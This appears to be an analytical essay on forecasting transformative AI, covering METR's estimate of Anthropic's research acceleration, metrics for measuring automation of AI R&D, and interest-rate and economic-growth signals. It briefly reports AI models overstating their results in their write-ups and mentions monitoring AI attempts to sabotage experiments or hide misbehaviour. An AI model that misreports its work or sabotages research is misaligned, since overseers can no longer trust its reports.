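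These dates aren't independent, because most of the methods use METR's estimate, Anthropic's own figures or researchers' self-reports. The February date needs the most caution. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. When a measurement is that uncertain and its central value is very unlikely under the model, the best estimate usually lies between the measurement and the model's prediction. Keeping only simulations that match 1.7 treats the measurement as exact and selects the runs with the most extreme settings. When the team also required a smaller acceleration of 1.2-fold in May 2026, the date moved later.

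The model may also be wrong in a way that no choice of settings can fix. The team investigated why the model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion. Filtering the model's simulations to match METR's figure therefore relies on a structure that has just forecast poorly.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot. This is a sensible range for planners, who should take 2027 seriously without making every plan depend on it. The team's latest forecast deserves more weight than its earlier ones because it draws on evidence from inside a leading company, but the team's forecasts have moved by years in both directions since April 2025.

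### Errors in compute estimates

Compute used to seem the best-measured input to these models, since outsiders can count chips and data centres. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability.

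The figure of under 10²⁶ FLOPs for most Claude models includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since the figure covers only "most" models. It may also not hold for other companies. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but can't see their data, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

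A rough calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3 used about 10²³ operations in 2020. If compute grew 3.6-fold a year, as in the figures Astral Codex Ten cites, a leading model in 2026 would use about 2 × 10²⁶. If the true figure were 5 × 10²⁵, compute would have grown 2.8-fold a year. Software would then have to have improved 3.8-fold a year, instead of threefold, for effective compute to have still grown 10.7-fold a year.

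That changes the date only slightly if both inputs keep growing as before, because their product is the same. It matters more if compute grows more slowly, as the AI Futures Project expects. A shortage of chips or money would then delay transformative AI less than the older figures imply.

The correction also affects r. If software efficiency improves 3.8-fold a year instead of threefold, it doubles about 20% more often. For the same research effort, every estimate of r then rises by about 20%, so 0.9 becomes 1.1 and a loop that seemed to be fading becomes one that speeds up. The compute figure in this example is invented, but the example shows how easily an error in the inputs could reverse the conclusion.

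Progress may need many chips even when training runs are smaller. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a company that uses less of it to train a released model has more left for the experiments that produce better algorithms. To find out whether experiments are the bottleneck, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their compute between training, experiments and serving customers, and how much research speeds up when experiments get a larger share.

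## Signals from inside AI companies

Modellers have to guess how AI companies divide their compute and how much AI speeds up their researchers, but the companies have records of both. Many forecasters therefore look first at the automation of AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI.

If AI can take over a demanding profession, AI research will probably be one of the first. AI companies use new models before anyone else, their staff know how to get the most out of them, and much of the work is programming, where AI is strongest. Automating AI research could also make every later capability arrive sooner than past trends suggest. *When AI Builds AI*, which describes a July 2025 expert workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls this automation "a potential source of major strategic surprise". Some experts disagreed and saw AI for research as an ordinary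 extension of existing software tools.

It isn't a complete warning system, since AI might disrupt the wider economy first.

Reports on this subject often mix up three quantities:

- Automation is the share of research work that AI does.
- Labour uplift is how many times more work researchers get done with AI than without it.
- Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve now than in a stated earlier period.

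Suppose AI instantly does half of a team's work and the staff move on to the other half. Automation is 50% and labour uplift is 2, but acceleration is less than 2 if the team still has to wait for experiments to run.

### What companies could measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics. These are the ones that bear most directly on how far automation has gone:

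| Metric | Sign of automation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of AI on research tasks, such as replicating a paper | Scores rise | Most test software engineering, and real research has vaguer goals |
| Trials comparing AI alone, people alone, and people with AI | AI alone does best | Results depend on the participants' skill and the choice of tasks |
| Staff surveys | Researchers report larger gains | People judge their own productivity badly |
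| Staff time, recorded by software | Researchers spend less time writing code and more time directing and reviewing AI | Priorities change, and software can't record thinking away from a screen |
| Headcount | The company needs fewer researchers | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| Compute use | AI working inside the company uses more compute relative to AI serving customers | Customer demand and efficiency gains also change the split |
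| Capital's share of research spending | Compute takes a larger share | Bigger training runs and dearer chips have the same effect |

Most of the others concern oversight, including how many of the defects in AI's work human reviewers miss, how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour, and what the systems are allowed to do without approval.

Evaluations and trials are leading indicators because they can show that AI can do a task before a company relies on it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the other metrics record automation that has already happened. But these lagging metrics may still come well before any effect on jobs outside the company, so they are useful to an employment ministry even if they come too late for a safety regulator.

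Research headcount is hard to interpret because it could rise until AI can do nearly everything. If AI does nine of the ten steps in a research project, each researcher gets much more done, so the company may want more people for the tenth step.

Capital's share of research spending has a similar problem, because it can rise without new automation. Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on staff and other research costs, so that capital's share is 75%. If chip prices rise by half and nothing else changes, the share rises to 9/11, or about 82%. A rising share would be more convincing evidence of automation if AI inside the company also used a growing part of the compute and researchers spent more of their day reviewing AI's work.

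Even accurate measurements of automation may not show how fast AI is improving, because capabilities could grow quickly while automation grows slowly. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated almost every task but still depends on people for one, such as setting the direction of research. Progress might hardly speed up until AI can do that task, and then speed up enormously, even though the share of automated work would barely change.

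### Trials, and why self-reports mislead

Asking researchers is the easiest way to measure labour uplift, but such self-reports can be very wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a METR trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers chose at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%.

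This result is weak evidence of what AI does for programmers now. METR began a follow-up in August 2025, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the new data under its work on assessing the acceleration of AI research. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers wouldn't take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the trial missed work where AI probably helped most.

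A newer design avoids that problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is the gain over an older model, so the gain over having no AI is presumably larger. But the estimate comes from a single task with an easily measured goal, and it counts only the time people spent working.

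The 2025 trial is still useful as evidence about self-reports. Developers thought AI saved them 20% of their time, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to AI researchers using much better tools.

Company surveys have other weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and added that it had found calibrated answers hard to get in its own work.

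### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of acceleration at an AI company. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic could decline requests for information, and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

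In the main published measurement, METR compared how fast scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic had never released, dating them by when most employees could first use them. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

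The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's older scores may understate what its models could do, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone may better reflect its progress.

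METR also used evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

All these figures are for well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to messier work and warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

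#### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic staff disagreed on the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

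According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. So far, the acceleration has therefore come mainly from people working with AI. But researchers described "signs of life" that suggest more independent contributions could come soon.

#### What Anthropic withheld

METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

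METR's independence had other limits. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

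There is some reason to trust METR's judgement anyway. Mowshowitz writes that its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so METR wasn't looking for this result. Its estimate is also close to Anthropic's. About six weeks earlier, the system card (safety documentation) for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. But these sources share the same internal data, so they could share the same error. Some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but a planner shouldn't treat a doubling as established or assume that it applies to other companies.

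### What a doubling implies about researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled the work that researchers get done. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Her first step separates software from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add. Let s be the old growth rate of software efficiency and c the growth rate of training compute, which hasn't changed. If software now improves k times as fast, and total growth has doubled, then

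ks + c = 2(s + c), so k = 2 + c/s

If software and compute previously contributed equally, c/s is 1 and k is 3, meaning software must improve three times as fast. If software contributed twice as much as compute, k is 2.5. Cotra gets a range of about 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra assumes that the pace of software progress is proportional to

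(labour)^½ × (compute for experiments)^½

If AI multiplies labour by L and compute for experiments stays on its old path, software progress speeds up by a factor of √L. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She thinks that after several months of this, researchers may now need an uplift of about 10, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

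The argument depends on these assumptions:

1. An extra point on AECI represents the same proportional increase in effective compute at every level.
2. Training compute has kept growing at its old rate.
3. AI caused nearly all of the acceleration.
4. Labour and experiments matter equally, and more of one can make up for less of the other.
5. Compute for experiments has grown no faster than before.

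METR's finding on training compute supports the second assumption. The third matters less than it might seem. If AI's contribution to the acceleration is only 1.7-fold, the figure Lifland and colleagues take from METR's estimates, k falls to about 2.1–2.4 and the required uplift to 4–6.

The fourth has a much larger effect. If the exponent on labour is a instead of ½, the required uplift is k^(1/a):

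| Exponent on labour | Uplift if k = 2 | Uplift if k = 2.5 | Uplift if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the fifth. A company whose researchers have far more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli starts from a model with exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on research compute. If both inputs grow 2.5-fold, software progress also speeds up 2.5-fold. The extra labour alone would have sped it up only 2.5^0.55 = 1.66-fold, which is 44% of the increase. Tadepalli's own estimate also puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

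METR's finding doesn't address this objection, because it concerns compute for training models rather than for experiments. But Tadepalli's argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, and doesn't by itself show how much extra compute its researchers got. AI would also deserve some credit if it was the reason the company bought more chips. The distinction between AI labour and compute still matters for forecasts, because a company can multiply AI labour much faster than it can obtain chips. Figures on how Anthropic uses its compute, one of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, would show whether Tadepalli is right.

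Cotra points out that an uplift of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. This is weak support, since staff voted with emoji and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Correcting for the 1.5-fold overestimate in the 2025 trial would lower the figure to 8, but on Tadepalli's account an uplift of 2.5 would be enough to explain the same acceleration. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, before Anthropic announced its first Mythos model, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Either the uplift grew very quickly after that or some of these figures are badly wrong.

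Cotra also says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends largely on whether r, the measure of returns to software research, is above 1, which the available estimates can't settle.

### What the companies report

Companies also publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

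The 26% is hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift. If AI did that share of the work with no human effort, and people spent the saved time on the rest, they would get 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as much done. Nearly all of a tenfold uplift would have to come from work that people still lead. AI might well speed that work up a great deal, and it improved between August and October, but the two figures clearly don't measure the same thing.

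OpenAI reports success rates instead. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), it estimated that for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed 46% of those they were given without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The 46% implies a 50% time horizon of slightly under three hours on this work, far below the 27 hours that METR measured on its own tasks. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. If they choose harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate could stay flat even as the agents do more of the work.

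OpenAI also said that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year, probably more than many of these researchers earn in salary. Running its own models costs OpenAI less than list prices, but this kind of spending would raise capital's share.

The number of lines of code is the least informative figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Infobae reported in October that the company put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not use the same method, but it is implausible that engineers became five times as productive in three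 months.

#### Open-ended research

AI does much worse when it has to produce a new idea. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which is a reason to be careful with automation figures based on a model's own ratings.

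In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

These tests are small, and the models they used are no longer the best, but the results are compatible with what the companies report. Engineering takes up much of the time in AI research, so AI can lead a quarter of the work and speed up the rest while people still decide what is worth trying and whether a result means anything. If that judgement is what limits progress, better results on open-ended research would be a more important signal than another rise in the share of automated work.

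### What outsiders can't see

Outsiders judge progress mainly from released models, which can hide an acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic's first Mythos model appeared, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Data on unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, and they raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

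Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was technically accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

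A company might exaggerate automation to attract investors and staff, or understate it to avoid regulation. Anthropic may have good reasons for its redactions. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anyone who worries about the pace of AI development therefore has a reason to want some of those details kept secret.

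Regular publication would be the simplest form of disclosure. Chan and colleagues rate evaluation scores and staff surveys as not very sensitive, and companies already have the accounts needed to calculate capital's share of spending. A fixed timetable would help because a company couldn't stop reporting an unfavorable number without others noticing. Companies would also need common definitions, or two of them could count the same task differently.

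A third party could instead collect the figures and publish an industry aggregate. This protects each company's secrets, but an average can hide how much the leader has sped up. If one company's progress has doubled in speed and two others' hasn't changed, the average speedup is only 1.33x, although the leader may be the one that matters. Publishing the highest figure without naming the company would fix this. Outsiders can already roughly estimate some metrics, such as headcount from professional networking sites and compute use from reported spending.

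Companies could give the most sensitive information to governments in confidence. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI tried to subvert research, how compute is divided, and the share of spending that goes to capital. Existing law covers only part of this. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, and California requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. With this information, officials could prepare earlier, but the public would have to trust their interpretation, as it now has to trust METR's.

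Whichever option governments choose, somebody outside the company has to check the numbers. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire independent organisations to collect the data with standard methods, particularly for staff surveys. Outside checks would matter even more if governments tied spending or regulation to the results, because companies would have a stronger reason to influence the figures. The figures also need to be published quickly. If AI is improving at twice its old rate, figures published a year late miss as much progress as figures published two years late would have missed before.

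## Signals from financial markets, investment and growth

Bond and share prices are public every day, whereas AI companies choose what to disclose about their research. Investors lose money if they misjudge the future, so if enough of them expected transformative AI soon, some prices should already look unusual. Spending on chips and data centres also reflects what companies expect, while revenue and productivity show what AI is doing now.

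### Why interest rates might rise first

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) should rise if people expect transformative AI. People save mainly to have money when they will need it more. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years, or dead by then, has less reason to save. When people save less, borrowers compete for a smaller supply of money and have to pay higher interest.

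A simple version of the standard formula is:

1/(1 + r) = E[1/(1 + g)] / (1 + ρ)

Here r is the real interest rate for one year, g is the growth in people's consumption over that year, and ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting. E means the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The formula assumes that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

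If ρ is 1% and everyone is certain that consumption will grow by 2%, then 1 + r = 1.01 × 1.02, so r is 3.0%. If there is instead a 90% chance of 2% growth and a 10% chance of 30% growth, the average of 1/(1 + g) is 0.9/1.02 + 0.1/1.3 = 0.959, and r rises to about 5.3%. Extinction risk also raises r, because a dollar would have no value after extinction and that outcome adds zero to the average. A 1% chance of extinction within the year raises r from 3.0% to 4.1%.

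Investors care more about longer-term bonds, so the table applies the same formula to a ten-year bond, assuming growth either stays at 2% or jumps to 30% after five years.

| Chance of the jump | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 7.6% |

In early December 2026, ten-year US government bonds that protect against inflation yielded 2.95% above inflation (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). Read literally, the table implies that investors see almost no chance of a jump, but the formula tends to give rates that are too high even without AI, so it predicts changes in rates better than their level.

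In the essay that became their paper, Chow and colleagues estimated how much the prospect of transformative AI would raise the real interest rate on 30-year bonds. They assumed that growth would jump to 30% if AI went well and that humanity would die out if it didn't. A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would raise the rate by 0.5 percentage points, and a 20% chance would raise it by 1.1. Cotra's 2022 forecast, which had a median of 2040, would raise it by about three points, from 2.8% to 5.9%. An even chance by 2032 would raise it by 6.5 points. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were making a very expensive mistake.

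Share prices are harder to interpret. Shares would soar if AI made companies rich but become worthless if it killed everyone, and higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits. Governments might also take much of the profit. In 2023, some leading AI companies also weren't on the stock market, but this matters less now that investors can buy shares in Anthropic.

### What past rates show

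Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years, and found that higher rates tended to come before faster growth. The periods overlap and the four economies move together, so the charts contain fewer independent observations than they appear to.

Their paper adds a better test, using surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. When forecasters raised their estimate of long-run growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. The formula above assumes a full point, so rates may respond to AI much less than the table shows. Changes in expected growth also explained no more than 10% of the changes in rates.

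US ten-year real rates have risen from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.95%. Chow and colleagues used a line fitted to the four countries' data to forecast 2.6% annual growth over the next decade from the 1.6% rate. The same line gives about 4% growth for a rate of 2.95%. They warned against taking the line seriously, but even if it is right, a decade of 4% growth would be strong for a rich country but far from an industrial revolution.

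The rise in rates may have little to do with expected growth. Data-centre construction has added to demand in an economy already at full employment with inflation above target, which pushes rates up whatever growth people expect by 2040. Rates can also move a lot in a week. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.91% on 13 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

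### Why low rates might mislead

Perhaps few bond traders have thought seriously about transformative AI. If they shared the expectations of Anthropic's staff, whose survey answers implied US growth of 17.1% in 2030, the formula would put the one-year real rate for 2030 at about 18%. In a March interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

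Chow and colleagues reply that a minority should be enough to move prices, because anyone who expects rates to rise can profit by betting against long-dated bonds. They estimated that the US government bond market alone offered about $1 trillion in gains if rates were three percentage points too low. But a trader might lose money for years before other investors agreed. If they agreed only once AI had made everyone rich or killed them, the winnings would be worth little. So a well-informed minority could expect transformative AI soon without moving rates much.

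The gains might also go to only a few people. If investors saw a 10% chance that their consumption would grow by 30%, that alone would raise the one-year interest rate to 5.3%. If they also saw a 2% chance that their consumption would halve, perhaps because they lose their jobs to AI, the rate would fall back to 3.1%, close to what it would be if they expected nothing unusual. People save more when they fear a large loss, which lowers interest rates, so even a small chance of such a loss can offset the effect of a much larger chance of a gain.

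Chow and colleagues reply that prices mostly reflect the views of wealthy investors, who would be the most likely to gain, and that 30% growth could hardly happen without benefiting nearly everyone. The first point is reasonable, but the second is less convincing because an economy can grow very fast while many people's wages fall. But inequality doesn't have to lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models people competing to be wealthy when AI arrives, which raises one-year rates to 10–16%.

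Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept one version of this objection. If growth brings new goods that people want badly, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich they become. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing in 2040 might save more to afford it.

Ageing populations, government borrowing and central banks all affect interest rates. Chow and colleagues say that growth of 30% would outweigh these influences. It probably would if investors were confident that such growth was coming, but not if they thought it had a 10% chance. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors as a group don't think explosive, widely shared growth is likely within ten years, but we can't tell from rates whether investors put the chance at 2% or 15%.

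### Bond yields when new models appear

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tests whether bond yields react to news about AI. It measures how US government bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model, and compares these changes with those around randomly chosen dates in the same years.

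Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier or later at about the same time. The fall was clear around the 17 releases when the forecast moved earlier, and statistically insignificant around the other 13. Dropping any one release made little difference.

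The result is less solid over longer periods. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release, the fall for the 17 releases passed both main statistical tests, even after correcting for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days on each side, it passed only one.

The direction is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. On the standard theory, each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Thirty releases would then have lowered it by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe because that is most of the normal growth in rich countries. The theory also allows another explanation, that each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points.

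Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. Good news about AI might enrich shareholders while worrying people who hold safe bonds. It might also give more money to wealthy households that save most of it. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a third explanation, that AI improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. If that were the only explanation, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened around the 17 releases. It narrowed slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount.

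*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run, and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This is consistent with investors expecting closed models to benefit fewer people, but other explanations are possible.

These studies suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI progress. They also weaken the case for treating low interest rates as a sign that transformative AI is far off. If good news about AI lowers yields, for whatever reason, rates could stay low until transformative AI arrives.

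### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in the economy of an approaching singularity, which he defined as the point at which economic growth passes 20% a year. That threshold is the lower end of Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

Nordhaus's main model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software. Information capital gets better and cheaper every year. If companies can easily use it in place of workers, they buy so much that its share of total costs rises even as its price falls. Growth then speeds up, because companies can produce more information capital but not more workers. If they can't easily replace workers, labour remains the bottleneck and growth slows. Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and added a seventh based on what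 consumers buy.

| What to measure | Sign of a singularity | What Nordhaus found in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on goods whose prices fall fastest | Takes a growing share | No, the share fell slightly |
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | No, it averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted down |
| Capital's share of national income | Rises towards 100% | Yes, by almost half a point a year since 2000 |
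| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | No, it fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year afterwards |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises rapidly | No, it fell slightly |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Yes, but software was still only 1.6% in 2012 |
| Real wages | Rise faster and faster | No, growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% |

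In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passed 20% when capital's share of income passed 80%. If the trend since 2000 continues, capital's share would reach 80% in about 2100, plus or minus 20 years. The other test with a positive result gives a date more than a century away.

Those dates deserve little weight because Nordhaus extended past trends, whereas in a singularity those trends would accelerate. In his simulation, decades pass before growth becomes extremely fast, so most of the tests could stay negative until fairly late. They also wouldn't detect a breakthrough inside an AI company until it affected the wider economy.

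Newer data change some of the results. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, an apparent acceleration. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure that removes the effects of extra equipment and more intensive use of workers and machines, and that measure grew by only 0.07%. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had little effect on productivity so far, and they think the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. They report rising prices for memory chips and other data-centre inputs, whereas the singularity test requires capital goods to get cheaper.

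Information capital's share of the capital stock is the test that has moved most. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that US spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5% of GDP, while other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. If this continues, computers and software will make up a much larger part of the capital stock than Nordhaus's projection implied. But this test measures what companies buy, and they could be wrong about how much those purchases will earn.

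### What the spending reveals

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Rising memory prices suggest that buyers want more hardware than manufacturers can supply, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that buyers have lost confidence.

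US data-centre spending is running at about $840 billion a year. By Furman's figures, it is already a larger share of the economy than telecoms spending was in the boom of the late 1990s. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that the AI boom could require 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Wachter and Wachter in which spending on this scale, combined with industry forecasts, implies that companies expect very fast economic growth, although with great uncertainty.

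A simpler calculation suggests that companies could justify the spending without such high hopes. If it stayed at $840 billion a year, the data centres would eventually have to bring in at least that much each year to pay for themselves. This is about eight times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which passed $100 billion in July. An industry of that size would be enormous, but at 2.5% of US GDP it wouldn't amount to an industrial revolution. Some of that revenue will come from advertising and ordinary cloud computing. A company might also build data centres mainly because it fears falling behind its rivals.

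Revenue is better evidence than investment because customers are paying for something they can use today. The leading AI companies' annualised revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and July 2026, to $100 billion, but that is still only 0.3% of US GDP. If it tripled every year, it would reach about a quarter of today's US GDP by mid-2030, which would be close to proof that AI was transforming the economy. Planners can therefore learn a lot from whether the growth continues over the next two years.

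Revenue can still be misleadingly high or low. Some customers are start-ups that pay with investors' money, so part of the revenue depends on the same optimism as the share prices. Competition could also cut prices so much that revenue stalls while people use AI far more. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, which leaves plenty of room for growth but also means the economic effects are at an early stage.

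### How much growth the boom has caused

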